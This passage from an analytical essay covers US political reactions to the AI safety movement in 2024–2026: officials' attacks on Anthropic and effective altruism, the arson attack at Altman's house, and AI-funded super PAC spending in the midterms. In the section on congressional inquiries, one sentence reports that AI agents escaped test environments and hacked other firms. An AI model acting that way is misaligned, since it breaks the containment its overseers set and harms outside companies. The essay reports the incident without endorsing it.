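Someone threw a petrol bomb at Altman's house in San Francisco between 3 and 4 a.m. on 10 April 2026. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, 20, outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that officers found a manifesto in his backpack containing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had written online about the risk of extinction from AI and had reportedly posted 34 messages over about two years on the public chat server of PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to AI development.

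Transformer, which is sympathetic to the movement, traced Moreno-Gama's motive to the same "doomer" writings that had inspired Altman to help found OpenAI. It suggested that the attack might have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction before building a political movement that could channel their fear. Someone convinced that a company will kill everyone may decide that burning down its offices is the lesser evil, so campaigners have reason to be careful with their language. But Moreno-Gama's posts on an open chat server show shared beliefs at most, and none of the reported facts suggests that PauseAI knew of or encouraged an attack.

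PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment", and others in the AI safety movement quickly condemned it too. The people who celebrated the attack were mostly outsiders on Reddit and Instagram, some of whom offered to pay the suspect's bail. People had similarly cheered the man accused of killing a health insurance executive in 2024. Within 48 hours police also arrested two people for shooting at Altman's house, then released them while the investigation continued. They reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama.

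## Statements and acts of US officials

Officials who distrust the AI safety movement can open inquiries, cancel contracts or dismiss people, while bloggers and columnists can only publish their suspicions. In February and April 2026, the Trump administration took its harshest measures against people and companies with ties to the movement. It made its loudest attacks in September, and before the end of that month it signed an agreement with the company it was attacking. Official complaints began earlier, with a Republican senator's letter about a British research group.

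### Ted Cruz and the foreign agents law

On 21 November 2024 Ted Cruz of Texas, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to President Biden's attorney general, Merrick Garland, about the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit that studies AI policy. In the letter, which the Senate Commerce Committee (2024) published in full, Cruz argued that the Centre had broken the Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA). That law requires people who do political work in the United States on behalf of a foreign organisation or government to register with the Justice Department and disclose what they do.

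Cruz complained about the Centre's access to government. He wrote that its staff had lobbied policymakers in Washington, that it had spoken at one of the Senate's AI forums, and that it belonged to the US AI Safety Institute's consortium. It also seemed to him that the Centre had helped shape a draft from NIST, the federal standards agency, on preventing the misuse of powerful models. That week the Centre was co-hosting an invitation-only conference in San Francisco with Britain's AI Safety Institute.

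Some of this access was slight. The consortium had more than 200 members, and anyone may comment on a federal agency's proposals. The NIST draft is a better example of access because it cited the Centre several times, though citations are weak evidence that the Centre persuaded NIST.

Cruz's deeper objection was to policy ideas from abroad. Most of his letter attacks European regulation, which he thought would lead to censorship and leave America behind China. He did not mention effective altruism or human extinction. He described the Centre as apparently focused on "left-wing social policy", because it listed unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. He overlooked its origins in Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and the money it had received from Open Philanthropy, which later critics would have put first.

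Cruz's legal argument also had a weak point. FARA requires the agent acting in the United States to register, not the foreign body it represents, yet Cruz called the Centre the "principal of a foreign agent" and concluded that it should register. He would have had a better case against the Centre's American branch, which he dismissed as a shell with a virtual office.

The Senate Commerce Committee's press release *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) stated that Cruz had asked the department to investigate. But his letter requested only documents, to help with what FedScoop described as his own probe. It asked for any registration records and the department's correspondence with the Centre by 12 December.

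The Centre said it was aware of the request. Cruz became the committee's chairman in January 2025, which gave him far more power to pursue the matter, but no prosecution or hearing about the Centre is known to have followed. The next month, Trump's attorney general, Pam Bondi, told prosecutors to bring criminal FARA charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage, which made the action Cruz wanted less likely.

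### David Sacks accuses Anthropic

Eleven months after Cruz's letter, a White House official made an accusation against an American company, Anthropic. On 13 October 2025 Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, had published the essay "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear". It compared people facing advanced AI to a child who turns on the bedroom light and finds that the shapes in the dark are real creatures.

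David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, replied on X the next day. He accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and called it "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that he said was damaging start-ups.

The bills that Anthropic backed give little support to the charge of regulatory capture, because most of them exempt start-ups. The claim about the states is even harder to defend. One company could not have caused most of the more than a thousand AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, which covered subjects from deepfakes to hiring, and Anthropic did not endorse California's SB 53 until September of that year.

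Clark called the attack perplexing. Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn and a major Democratic donor, described Anthropic as one of "the good guys", and Sacks treated the praise as confirmation that the company sided with Trump's enemies. Amodei replied at length on 21 October, citing Anthropic's agreement with the Pentagon, its praise for much of Trump's AI Action Plan and its preference for a single federal standard. He added that SB 53 exempted smaller companies and that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers.

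Sacks denied that the government was targeting Anthropic. He said that the White House had approved Claude for use across the government only months earlier, and that he was merely voicing a policy disagreement. But he also complained in 2025 that Anthropic had recruited several of Biden's AI officials, so access to government was already a small part of the dispute.

His defence was sound when he made it, because the government was still buying the company's product and so was not punishing the company. The sanctions imposed four months later, in February 2026, invalidated that defence.

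### September 2026, day by day

On Saturday 12 September, Amodei published his call for a slowdown, and Sacks argued on the All-In podcast that donors and activists had organised the publicity around Jacob Coxon's resignation.

On Monday 14 September, at a conference held by the hosts of the All-In podcast, Trump told Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that "the robots will not be taking over" and called the idea a hoax. Scribner reports that he also likened the fear of AI to "Russiagate" and his impeachments.

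The same day, at about 12:30 p.m. in Washington, the X account of the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". About five hours later, it shared Michael's interview with Fox News, in which he described the ideology behind AI safety as "pretty dystopian".

The slogan and the interview came from one office, so they look less like the view of a whole department. After his failed negotiations with Anthropic, Michael had a grievance against the company that most of his colleagues did not share. However, Gold soon linked the post to the administration's wider campaign of pro-AI memes.

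Mother Jones' *The Trump administration’s hard-on for AI, explained* (2026) quotes a post on Truth Social, Trump's own platform, in which he said that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". In another post he claimed that those who warn of destruction by AI and those who oppose data centres were the same people who had warned about climate change. He called them revolutionaries for an evil cause and, without naming anyone, promised that the public would soon learn that they worked for people hostile to American interests.

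Hegseth's attack, including his phrase about "sanctimonious rhetoric", dates from 27 February, when he broke with Anthropic. Some accounts make it look more recent. Forlini, for example, quotes the phrase beside the Pentagon's September post. The attack is better evidence about the contract dispute than about the reaction to Coxon and Amodei.

The memo came the following week, and on 29 September Trump signed an accord with six technology companies, including Anthropic. The most intense period of the campaign therefore lasted a little over two weeks.

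### The memo

*Trump allies open new front against Anthropic CEO over AI "doomerism"* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) reported on 24 September that a memo attacking effective altruism had begun to circulate in the White House that week. AFP and others later called it a White House memo, which is misleading because its author was a Trump political adviser who did not work for the White House. The adviser wrote it for Trump to read, but nobody has shown that Trump read or adopted it.

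The memo mainly accuses effective altruism of having "built the AI-doom pipeline". It portrays the movement as a cultish fringe that puts foreigners before citizens, shrimp before families, hypothetical future people before the living, and possible machine minds before Americans. It also lists abortion, veganism and the idea that AI systems might deserve something like civil rights among the movement's offences. It mentions Sam Bankman-Fried but does not connect these causes to his fraud.

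Some of these charges are based on real arguments, including those of longtermists and Peter Singer. But "shrimp over families" turns an argument for counting animal suffering into a preference for animals over children. Effective altruists disagree among themselves about most of the list.

The memo also names Dario Amodei of Anthropic among those who "built" the movement's network, and treats his sister Daniela's marriage to Holden Karnofsky as part of "the Anthropic knot". It describes the family ties accurately. It does not directly attribute the views on abortion, animals or machine minds to Amodei, but readers will probably associate him with them because they appear in the same document.

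Curi and Caputo, who also spoke to people around the president, reported that Trump's surrogates saw Amodei as an easy foil six weeks before the midterm elections because of his politics and his focus on safety. Some in the White House thought Anthropic employed too many Biden-era liberals and "strange Californians". Months earlier, when Anthropic's staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and Trump, officials had advised against it because, one said, "Dario's a little too weird".

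That refusal was an act as well as an insult, because it kept Amodei away from the president. The official attributed it to Amodei's manner, not to a fear that he had already gained too much influence.

### What the officials objected to

The best-documented attacks by officials and their allies can be sorted by the main reason each speaker gave.

| Date | Speaker | Main objection | Complaint about access? |
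|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Ted Cruz | European-style rules and foreign influence | Yes, to federal agencies and Congress |
| October 2025 | David Sacks | State regulation | No |
| February 2026 | Pete Hegseth | Anthropic's limits on military uses | Yes, a supplier's "veto power" |
| 12 September 2026 | David Sacks | Regulation and organised publicity | No |
| 14 September | Donald Trump, to Jensen Huang | Belief in an AI takeover | No |
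| Mid-September | Donald Trump, on Truth Social | Guardrails and the critics' loyalty | No |
| 14 September | The Pentagon's technology office | Values that it contrasted with "Americanism" | No |
| 14 September | Emil Michael, on Fox News | A "dystopian" ideology | No |
| Week of 21 September | Author of the memo | Values and family ties | No, in the passages Axios quoted |
| 24 September | Unnamed officials and allies, to Axios | Amodei's manner and politics | Partly, in remarks about Biden-era staff |

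Two of the ten cases involved a clear complaint about access. Cruz objected to a foreign organisation's lobbying, and Hegseth to a supplier's power over its customer. Neither complaint concerned advocates whom donors had helped to place in government. In the seven cases from September, nobody complained about a government post, a fellowship or a right to test models. The closest complaint was about former officials who had joined Anthropic.

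The count's weakness is that reporters chose these remarks, and they are more likely to print a joke about shrimp than a complaint about secondments. Tyler Johnston found criticism of METR among the most common lines of attack on X, and some of the accounts spreading it had ties to the White House. A complete record of officials' posts might therefore contain more objections to access, but it would have to contain a great many to change the overall pattern for September.

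The officials' statements focus much more on policy and culture. Sacks argued that tougher rules would put the United States at a disadvantage to other countries, and the administration made the same argument about China. According to Forlini, officials also feared that slower AI development would cause the stock market to fall, because it depended heavily on AI companies. This motive is plausible. None of the statements in the table mention share prices, but officials had little reason to admit to such a motive.

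Mother Jones interprets Trump and Hegseth as treating AI like a dangerous dog that only a masculine owner can control. This cultural interpretation fits the officials' fondness for the word "dominant" and Trump's claim that a strong president is the only control AI needs. However, the magazine is hostile to the administration, and a president who wanted to avoid regulation for purely commercial reasons might use the same words.

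The cultural attacks probably helped advance the policy. Forlini describes them as a way to discredit public anxiety about AI before Congress could pass laws in response. Complaining about shrimp doesn't refute Amodei's argument for outside evaluators, but it may persuade Republican voters that the people making the argument despise them.

Critics outside government were more willing to attack access itself. In *Claude's cultish creators see AI doom*, a column for the conservative outlet the Blaze, Wilcox (2026) objected to Anthropic's recruitment of Tarun Chhabra, a former White House official, and Elizabeth Kelly, who had led the US AI Safety Institute. He argued that a network of think tanks and media projects helped the company bend regulation in its favour. The column appeared a week after Anthropic's stock market debut, which he said had valued the company at roughly $1.5 trillion.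 Investors who had worried about Trump's hostility had evidently come to accept it.

The writer Kevin Bass made a more specific allegation on the same Monday as the Pentagon's post. Protos had not checked his argument, but its article *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* sets it out in roughly these steps.

1. Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit in early 2025. Forbes put its size at no more than 0.8% of the company, which could be worth over $7 billion at Anthropic's May 2026 valuation.
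2. A higher valuation for Anthropic leaves the couple's philanthropies with more to give away.
3. These philanthropies support METR, which assesses Anthropic's models.
4. METR therefore has a reason to be kind to Anthropic.

The first two steps describe a real financial interest. Moskovitz replied that the shares were all in the foundation and brought him no personal benefit, but his grantees might still have an interest in the shares' value. Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, said that the shares had not gone to his organisation. The final step is weaker, because METR says it takes no money from AI companies (though they give it free use of their models) and has since publicly contradicted Anthropic about the company's own risk threshold.

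Bass, who was not an official, called for a congressional investigation in a post that drew nearly 5 million views. He had just read Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees, so the prospect of new access clearly provoked him. Officials did not take up his complaint in their remarks that day.

### Cooperation in the same months

Officials who disliked Anthropic still dealt with it when they needed its products, as they did in the April talks about Mythos. Curi and Caputo note that some in the administration had set their complaints aside before.

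The White House accord of 29 September is stronger evidence that the administration was not determined to keep safety advocates out of AI companies, because Trump chose to sign it at the height of the campaign. The six companies agreed to internal controls, outside auditors and board committees to oversee them, much the same scrutiny Amodei had called for two weeks earlier. The administration could have insisted on ordinary accountants or left evaluators out altogether.

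A less generous interpretation is that Trump accepted some access for safety organisations in order to avoid their policies. A voluntary accord may help to keep Congress from passing binding rules, and preventing such rules was one of the administration's main aims. If so, access probably troubled him less than regulation did.

Republicans in Congress did not unite behind the campaign either. Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn continued to press for rules on AI companies. Even Huang, who had agreed with Trump about the slowdown, faced questions from House investigators. *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (Hendrix and Jackson 2026) lists interviews scheduled with him and Nvidia's general counsel for 1 and 2 December about how restricted chips had reached China. Brian Fitzpatrick, a Pennsylvania Republican, was among those who wanted answers.

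### What followed by December

The clearest penalties were the sanctions on Anthropic and Collin Burns's removal from CAISI, which both came before the September campaign. In their accounts of the campaign, Scribner, Forlini, and Curi and Caputo mention no official who lost a job that autumn over ties to effective altruism, and neither does AFP in its report of 9 November.

This is weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems, because few people from the movement still held senior federal posts. The junior fellowships are a better test of tolerance, and no order to close them had become public by early December.

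Cuts to federal funding would have done little harm to most AI safety organisations, because private donors fund them. RAND is an exception because it earns much of its income from federal contracts. It also had prominent ties to the movement, so an administration that wanted to punish organisations for their access could have started there. The press accounts of the campaign report no such cut.

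#### A tax inquiry into different groups

On 22 September, the week the memo circulated, two Republican committee chairmen, Jason Smith of the Ways and Means Committee and John Moolenaar of the Select Committee on China, asked the Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service to look into tax-exempt groups that oppose data centres. The request was not an attack on AI safety organisations, although Trump had claimed that the opponents of data centres and the people who fear AI are the same.

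RedState's *Congress Follows the Money Behind Anti-Data Center Push* (2026) reports that the People's Forum, BreakThrough News and Tricontinental received subpoenas in July after refusing the committee's requests for documents. The chairmen alleged that a network tied to Neville Roy Singham, a rich American based in Shanghai, had moved $278 million into left-wing advocacy through shell companies and an anonymous fund. They also cited a report linking the Party for Socialism and Liberation to 21 campaigns against data centres in 14 states. RedState, a conservative site that supports the inquiry, names no AI safety organisation among the inquiry's targets.

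The evidence of Chinese interference is limited as well. OpenAI said in June that it had banned accounts, probably run from China, that used ChatGPT to write material attacking American data centres. It found that the accounts had exploited existing arguments over electricity prices, and it did not describe ordinary opponents of the data centres as tools of a foreign state.

Still, the letter shows what a tax inquiry into the safety movement might look like. The chairmen asked whether donor-advised funds had hidden the source of foreign money. Much of Horizon's money came through such funds. This is legal and common among American charities, but an official looking for a reason to ask questions could easily use it.

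Tax officials and prosecutors tend to keep inquiries secret in their early stages, so an undisclosed investigation of a safety group could exist. The absence of public signs suggests only that the campaign had not produced a visible case by December.

#### Clayton's force and the Justice Department

The duties of Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force are directed at the dangers of AI rather than at the people who warn about them. The force is responsible for "plans for responding to SI-enabled threats" (SI stands for super intelligence), according to Mint's *How to ensure that AI disruption doesn’t leave workers behind*.

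Trump also said the force would consult consumers, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure, AI companies and public interest groups, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). AI safety organisations could qualify as public interest groups, which would give them a new route into the White House. Clayton's decision on whether to invite them will be better evidence of the administration's attitude than further posts on X.

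The Justice Department created its own task force in a memorandum of 13 October and announced it on 5 November. National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) explains that the task force will coordinate the department's criminal and civil cases involving AI, recommend enforcement priorities and work with Clayton's task force. It will also absorb the team that challenges state AI laws and advise on legislation that avoids "burdensome regulation".

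The memorandum directs the task force at foreign states, international criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud "or other unlawful conduct". The last phrase is broad, but it covers only conduct that breaks a law, and advocating a slowdown is legal. In a statement reproduced in Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), Attorney General Todd Blanche spoke of "bad actors at home or abroad" who might manipulate the technology, but did not mention effective altruism.

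The task force threatens the laws that the AI safety movement supports more than it threatens the movement's members. The team it absorbed exists to contest state rules such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act.

#### Congressional inquiries

Most of the inquiries in Congress concerned AI companies. In August, 51 House Democrats signed letters asking OpenAI and Anthropic how their agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other firms, and called for hearings (Stanciuc, 2026, *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*). A month later, Trump's officials attacked Anthropic's philosophy.

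Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress, and gain the power to issue subpoenas, on 3 January 2027. The most recent plans in Hendrix and Jackson's tracker concern Nvidia's chips, the Department of Homeland Security's technology contractors, and Google's treatment of schools that turn off its AI. Representative Greg Casar, a co-sponsor of the bill to ban superintelligence, led the letter about Google.

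The change of majority also makes the investigation that Bass wanted much less likely, because Republicans will lose the committee majorities that could compel effective altruism's funders to testify. They can still write letters about the movement, but any serious inquiry would have to come from the administration or a state.

### How effective altruists replied

Effective altruism has no leader, so nobody could answer the Pentagon for the whole movement. AFP spoke to several people at the movement's New York conference in mid-October, after the New York Post had called the movement a "wacky cult" and the Daily Caller had written of an "AI Doomsday Cartel". Sjir Hoeijmakers, who runs Giving What We Can, thought it was good to have no leader, but admitted that because of this "sometimes the story doesn't get told".

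Zachary Robinson of the Centre for Effective Altruism treated the attention as an opportunity. He said that people were curious about the movement, that its ideas were "just strange enough" for others to misunderstand them in good faith, and that the movement could explain them better. He also said it would be false to equate effective altruism with AI safety. That is a fair description of the movement's budget, but it is also clearly convenient when AI safety is the part under attack.

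Hoeijmakers was more willing to admit that the movement had power. He said it had grown large enough to influence the world, "and that's getting noticed". Critics believe much the same, but he thought the influence was good. Nadav Brandes, a geneticist at the conference, agreed with him and credited the movement's pioneers with getting people to take AI risk seriously.

Peter Singer (2026) was less conciliatory, writing on 20 October in *The critics of the effective altruism movement don’t understand it* that the Pentagon's slogan revealed more about the administration than about effective altruism. He contrasted Trump's low approval ratings with the movement's majority support among people who know its principles. The comparison is skewed in the movement's favour, because Trump's ratings come from the whole public and few Americans could describe those principles.

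Singer's argument about the charities was stronger. Donors following the advice of evaluators such as GiveWell had directed $1.4 billion to life-saving programmes, while the administration had made deep cuts to foreign aid. This is a good answer to the charge that effective altruists care more about shrimp than about families. But it would not satisfy the memo's author, who also objected to putting foreigners before citizens, because most of the people these charities help are foreigners.

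Anthropic instead distanced itself from effective altruism. Amanda Askell, the philosopher who helps write the principles that guide Claude, had described it as "not a theme of the organization", and Amodei continued to say that he was not a member and to promote the benefits of AI. The strategy was understandable for a company about to sell shares to the public, but it left Robinson and Singer to defend the movement while its most powerful supposed member denied belonging to it.

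## Election spending and results

In August 2025, more than a year before Trump's officials denounced effective altruism, AI industry donors began organising against candidates who favour stricter regulation. Supporters of regulation set up a rival network within months. Election money buys advertisements rather than institutional access such as a post inside government, but it influences who writes the laws and makes the wealth of safety donors publicly visible.

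### Two networks and their donors

Both sides work mainly through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. Super PACs must report their donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC), but the non-profits linked to them can usually keep their donors secret.

KBIA names the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as the founders of Leading the Future. The network wants light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. It copied Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which raised a very large sum for the 2024 elections and used it to punish critics and reward friends in both parties. HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026) reports that Leading the Future also has a non-profit, Build American AI, for issue advertising.

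Leading the Future announced much larger totals than its main committee reported in its filings. It claimed to have raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, HR NEWS reports, but the committee's FEC filing showed $50.3 million. By April 2026 it was claiming more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, which carries Bloomberg's post-election tally, describes this money as "committed", so the total probably included pledges. Brockman later backed out of a pledge to make a second gift of $25 million. Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, said in October that he would not give again.

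Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation leads Public First with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman. WYSU (2026) reports that Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First's related non-profit, Public First Action, in February 2026, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines". *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) notes that Anthropic barred the use of its gift in elections and that Dario Amodei personally gave $1 million.

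The source of the rest is much less clear, and critics who complain of hidden money have a fair point. Public First Action does not disclose its donors, although Carson has said that they include employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to an article on the website of Rep. Lieu's office. Anthropic's restriction is also weaker than it sounds, since a group with $20 million for public education can reserve its other donors' money for elections.

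| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Largest known donors | Andreessen and Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million | Anthropic, $20 million (not for elections); Amodei, $1 million |
| Committee for Democrats | Think Big | Jobs and Democracy PAC |
| Committee for Republicans | American Mission | Defending Our Values PAC |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
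| Candidates for Congress backed | 48 | 17 |
| Elected | 41, with two races uncalled just after the vote | 10 |

Other counts are lower. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that found $79 million of AI money in 68 House and Senate races. Spending on state contests probably explains part of the gap, as Leading the Future put over $2 million into the race for governor of Florida. On any count, the AI networks spent far less than Elon Musk, who put more than $445 million into the elections.

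Neither network belongs to one party, but Leading the Future's founders lean Republican in their wider giving. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026) report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Andreessen and Horowitz gave $116 million over the cycle and the Brockmans $50 million, most of it to Republicans.

Leading the Future may be a backlash against safety advocates. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, argues in Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, that Leading the Future's founders were responding directly to Anthropic's work on AI laws. If he is right, they were reacting to influence over legislation rather than to anyone's job in government. Safety donors' election spending cannot have provoked them, because Public First came later.

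### What the advertisements said

Most voters would not have known that AI donors were paying for the advertisements they saw. News Times (2026) describes the text of both networks' advertisements as so generic that it almost seemed computer-generated. In Texas, American Mission spent about $372,000 on an advertisement that called the Republican Chris Gober a "MAGA warrior". The Texas Tribune (2026) reports that the advertisement did not explicitly refer to AI and mentioned technology investment only as a way to "defeat China".

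Leading the Future's campaign against Alex Bores in New York emphasised his former job at Palantir, a data company that works for the immigration agency ICE. Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale was one of the network's donors, so the network probably did not choose the theme out of principle. In Kansas, by contrast, the conservative group Alliance for a Better Future talked about AI, warning that left-wing politicians would regulate it "for their benefit".

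None of these messages attacked a candidate for ties to effective altruism or to an AI safety organisation. On 16 September, two days after the Pentagon's slogan against effective altruism, Leading the Future announced $2 million for Republican Senate candidates. Its strategist Zac Moffatt spoke of innovation and of protecting workers and families, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, and did not mention effective altruism. These are only a few advertisements from a long campaign, and others may have mentioned "doomers". But campaign professionals choose the attacks they expect to move voters, and here they chose immigration, China and loyalty to Trump.

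### Alex Bores in Manhattan

The Democratic primary in New York's 12th district on 23 June was the most direct contest between the two networks. Leading the Future had made Bores, who co-wrote New York's RAISE Act, its first target, and it spent about $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to help him, and Rogelberg puts the total from all pro-safety committees at $19 million.

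Bores lost to another state legislator, Micah Lasher, by 39% to 35%, with Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, third on 10%. Leading the Future could claim to have beaten the author of a safety law, but Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety. After winning, he promised much the same rules as Bores and told the two AI companies behind the networks that he would not take his cues from either of them.

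Lasher was the chosen successor of the retiring congressman, Jerry Nadler, and had a base on the West Side and the support of Governor Kathy Hochul, his former boss, according to City & State's *Micah takes Manhattan* (2026). Bores had strong union support, but most of the party establishment backed Lasher, according to West Side Spirit's *Bores in Defeat Says A.I. is “the Fight of Our Time”* (2026). Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community* (2026) describes the candidates' views on Israel as a key focus of the race.

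A super PAC funded by the former mayor Michael Bloomberg also spent $10 million supporting Lasher. Together with Leading the Future's $8 million, this brought spending against Bores or for Lasher, his main rival, to about $18 million, almost exactly what the safety committees spent for Bores. The two sums may largely have cancelled each other out, so that Nadler's endorsement and the geography of Manhattan decided the race.

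The attacks may have helped Bores. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reports that he became nationally known as Leading the Future's top target. Without the attacks, he would probably have received less attention and less money from AI safety supporters, and he might have finished further behind.

### Scott Wiener in San Francisco

Scott Wiener, the author of SB 1047 and SB 53, ran for the San Francisco seat Nancy Pelosi was giving up and won in November. Public First transferred $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*.

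The result shows that sponsoring two of the country's best-known AI safety bills did not end Wiener's political career, even in the city where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters. It is weaker evidence that his AI bills helped him, because he had represented San Francisco in the state senate for almost ten years and was at least as well known for his housing laws. Neither Bloomberg nor TechCrunch names him among Leading the Future's main targets, although he had done more than Bores to bring AI safety into state law. The network may have judged him too well established to beat.

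### Safety money behind Republicans

Public First also backed Republicans, partly because a federal safety law is likely to need votes from both parties. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) gives two examples.

In Alabama's 2nd district, Public First's network spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques in the Republican primary. He won the nomination but lost in November to the sitting Democrat, Shomari Figures, although a new map favoured Republicans and crypto donors had spent more than $200,000 against Figures. In Nebraska, Public First spent $263,000 in the primary for Senator Pete Ricketts, who had co-sponsored a bill to limit chip exports to China. He held his seat against an independent, Dan Osborn. Fairshake spent $13.5 million against Osborn, about fifty times what Public First spent for Ricketts, so safety donors deserve very little credit for the result.

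The network also supported Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah, who had introduced a bill on testing AI systems for nuclear risks. These candidates accepted help from a group tied to Anthropic, or at least were not hurt by it in their primaries, despite Trump's February ban on the company's products. Republican primary voters are the people most likely to share Trump's dislikes. Marques won even though his rivals had every reason to bring up Anthropic's money if it would have turned these voters against him.

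### The November results

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, taking Senate seats in states including Texas, Ohio, Iowa and Kansas. UA.News reports that several Republicans backed by Public First lost and that the Democrats it backed did better. Leading the Future also lost most of its closest contests.

| Contest | Industry money | Pro-regulation money | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
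| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham (R) | None reported | Annie Andrews (D) |
| Montana, 1st district | About $590,000 for Aaron Flint (R) | More than $1 million against Flint | Flint's Democratic opponent |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (R), in the primary | $612,000 against Buckhout | Don Davis (D) |
| Colorado, 8th district | None reported | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (R); $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (D), in the primary | Rutinel |

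The money spent against Flint and Buckhout came from Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that activists launched in June to counter the industry's groups. In Colorado, Public First paid for the campaign against Evans, while a committee funded by the crypto billionaire Chris Larsen supported Rutinel. Rutinel had helped design Colorado's AI law and made such laws central to his campaign.

The largest sum spent on a competitive race went to South Carolina. Trump had won the state by 18 points in 2024, yet Graham got only 46.5% of the vote. Andrews had nicknamed Graham "Data Center Darline", and Carson concluded that "being pro-data center can't help you".

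Republicans also lost a Senate seat in Kansas, the first Democrats had won there in 94 years, according to Hindustan Times' *Ken Paxton to Mike Collins* (2026). White found only $81,000 of AI money in that race, so a Republican could evidently lose a safe seat in 2026 without millions from AI donors. The Straits Times' *US midterms* points to party-wide causes: the president's party usually loses seats at midterms, and voters were angry about the cost of living and the war in Iran.

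Polls differ greatly on how much AI mattered to voters. In exit polling, 56% of voters called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in their decision, Daily Caller News Foundation reports. When the pollster David Shor's firm asked voters to rate 39 issues, AI came 29th, according to Rogelberg's article in June. It had risen to 22nd, about level with crime, in figures Mowshowitz relayed after Jacob Coxon's resignation in September.

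The difference is partly due to the questions asked. A voter can sincerely call AI a major factor when a pollster asks about it and still care more about twenty other issues. The exit poll also combined AI with data centres. Miller and colleagues describe Democrats in Texas, Ohio and Wisconsin campaigning on data centres, which voters can care about without fearing human extinction. Shor's rankings are the better guide to how much AI mattered in the election because they compare it with other concerns, although they date from before the final weeks of the campaign.

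Republicans who work with the industry still thought it had cost them votes. Greta Joynes, a Republican lobbyist, said the argument about beating China "did not resonate at all" where the party needed it. This was the administration's main argument against the AI safety movement, so the September campaign seems to have won few votes, though it may also have lost few.

### Why a winning record proves little

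Candidates backed by the industry-funded Leading the Future won 85% of their races, and those backed by Public First won 59%. The difference mostly reflects which candidates each network picked, since Leading the Future backed many people in safe seats. If a donor backs 40 candidates who each have a 95% chance of winning anyway, about 38 will win, even if the donation changed none of the results.

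The spokesman for Fairshake, the group on which Leading the Future was modelled, claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) separates the races by how close they were and finds that Fairshake's side won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive.

In close races, donors send money where they fear losing, so a candidate who gets late money is often already in trouble. Leading the Future's allies spent heavily in South Carolina in the final weeks because Graham's seat looked less and less safe. Her defeat therefore does not show that the money hurt her, and Lasher's victory does not show that $8 million of attacks elected him. Measuring the effect would require two nearly identical races, only one of which received the money.

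The AI networks also spent little on close contests, which left researchers few to study. Sledge calculated in late October that the networks had spent $50.7 million in the primaries and only 5% of their direct spending on contested general-election races. He concluded that the industry had retreated because the public had turned against it. Leading the Future said that it preferred primaries because money does more there to make a candidate known and shape the candidate's approach to AI policy. Both explanations may be true. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) had predicted much more spending in the autumn, but the network finished with over $20 million unspent.

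Helping a candidate win may not secure the policies a donor wants. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million to help Byron Donalds, a Republican who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the network's top beneficiaries, called for federal guardrails.

Spending can still work by frightening politicians who are not on the ballot. Molly White told NPR, in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), that a main purpose of these super PACs was to send a message to other candidates. The evidence that this works is mixed. After the election, Alex Jacquez, a former Biden adviser, said members of Congress would now fear voters more than pro-AI money. But intimidation would be hard to detect, because a legislator who drops a safety bill to avoid an attack rarely announces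 it.

### Leicht's warning about safety money

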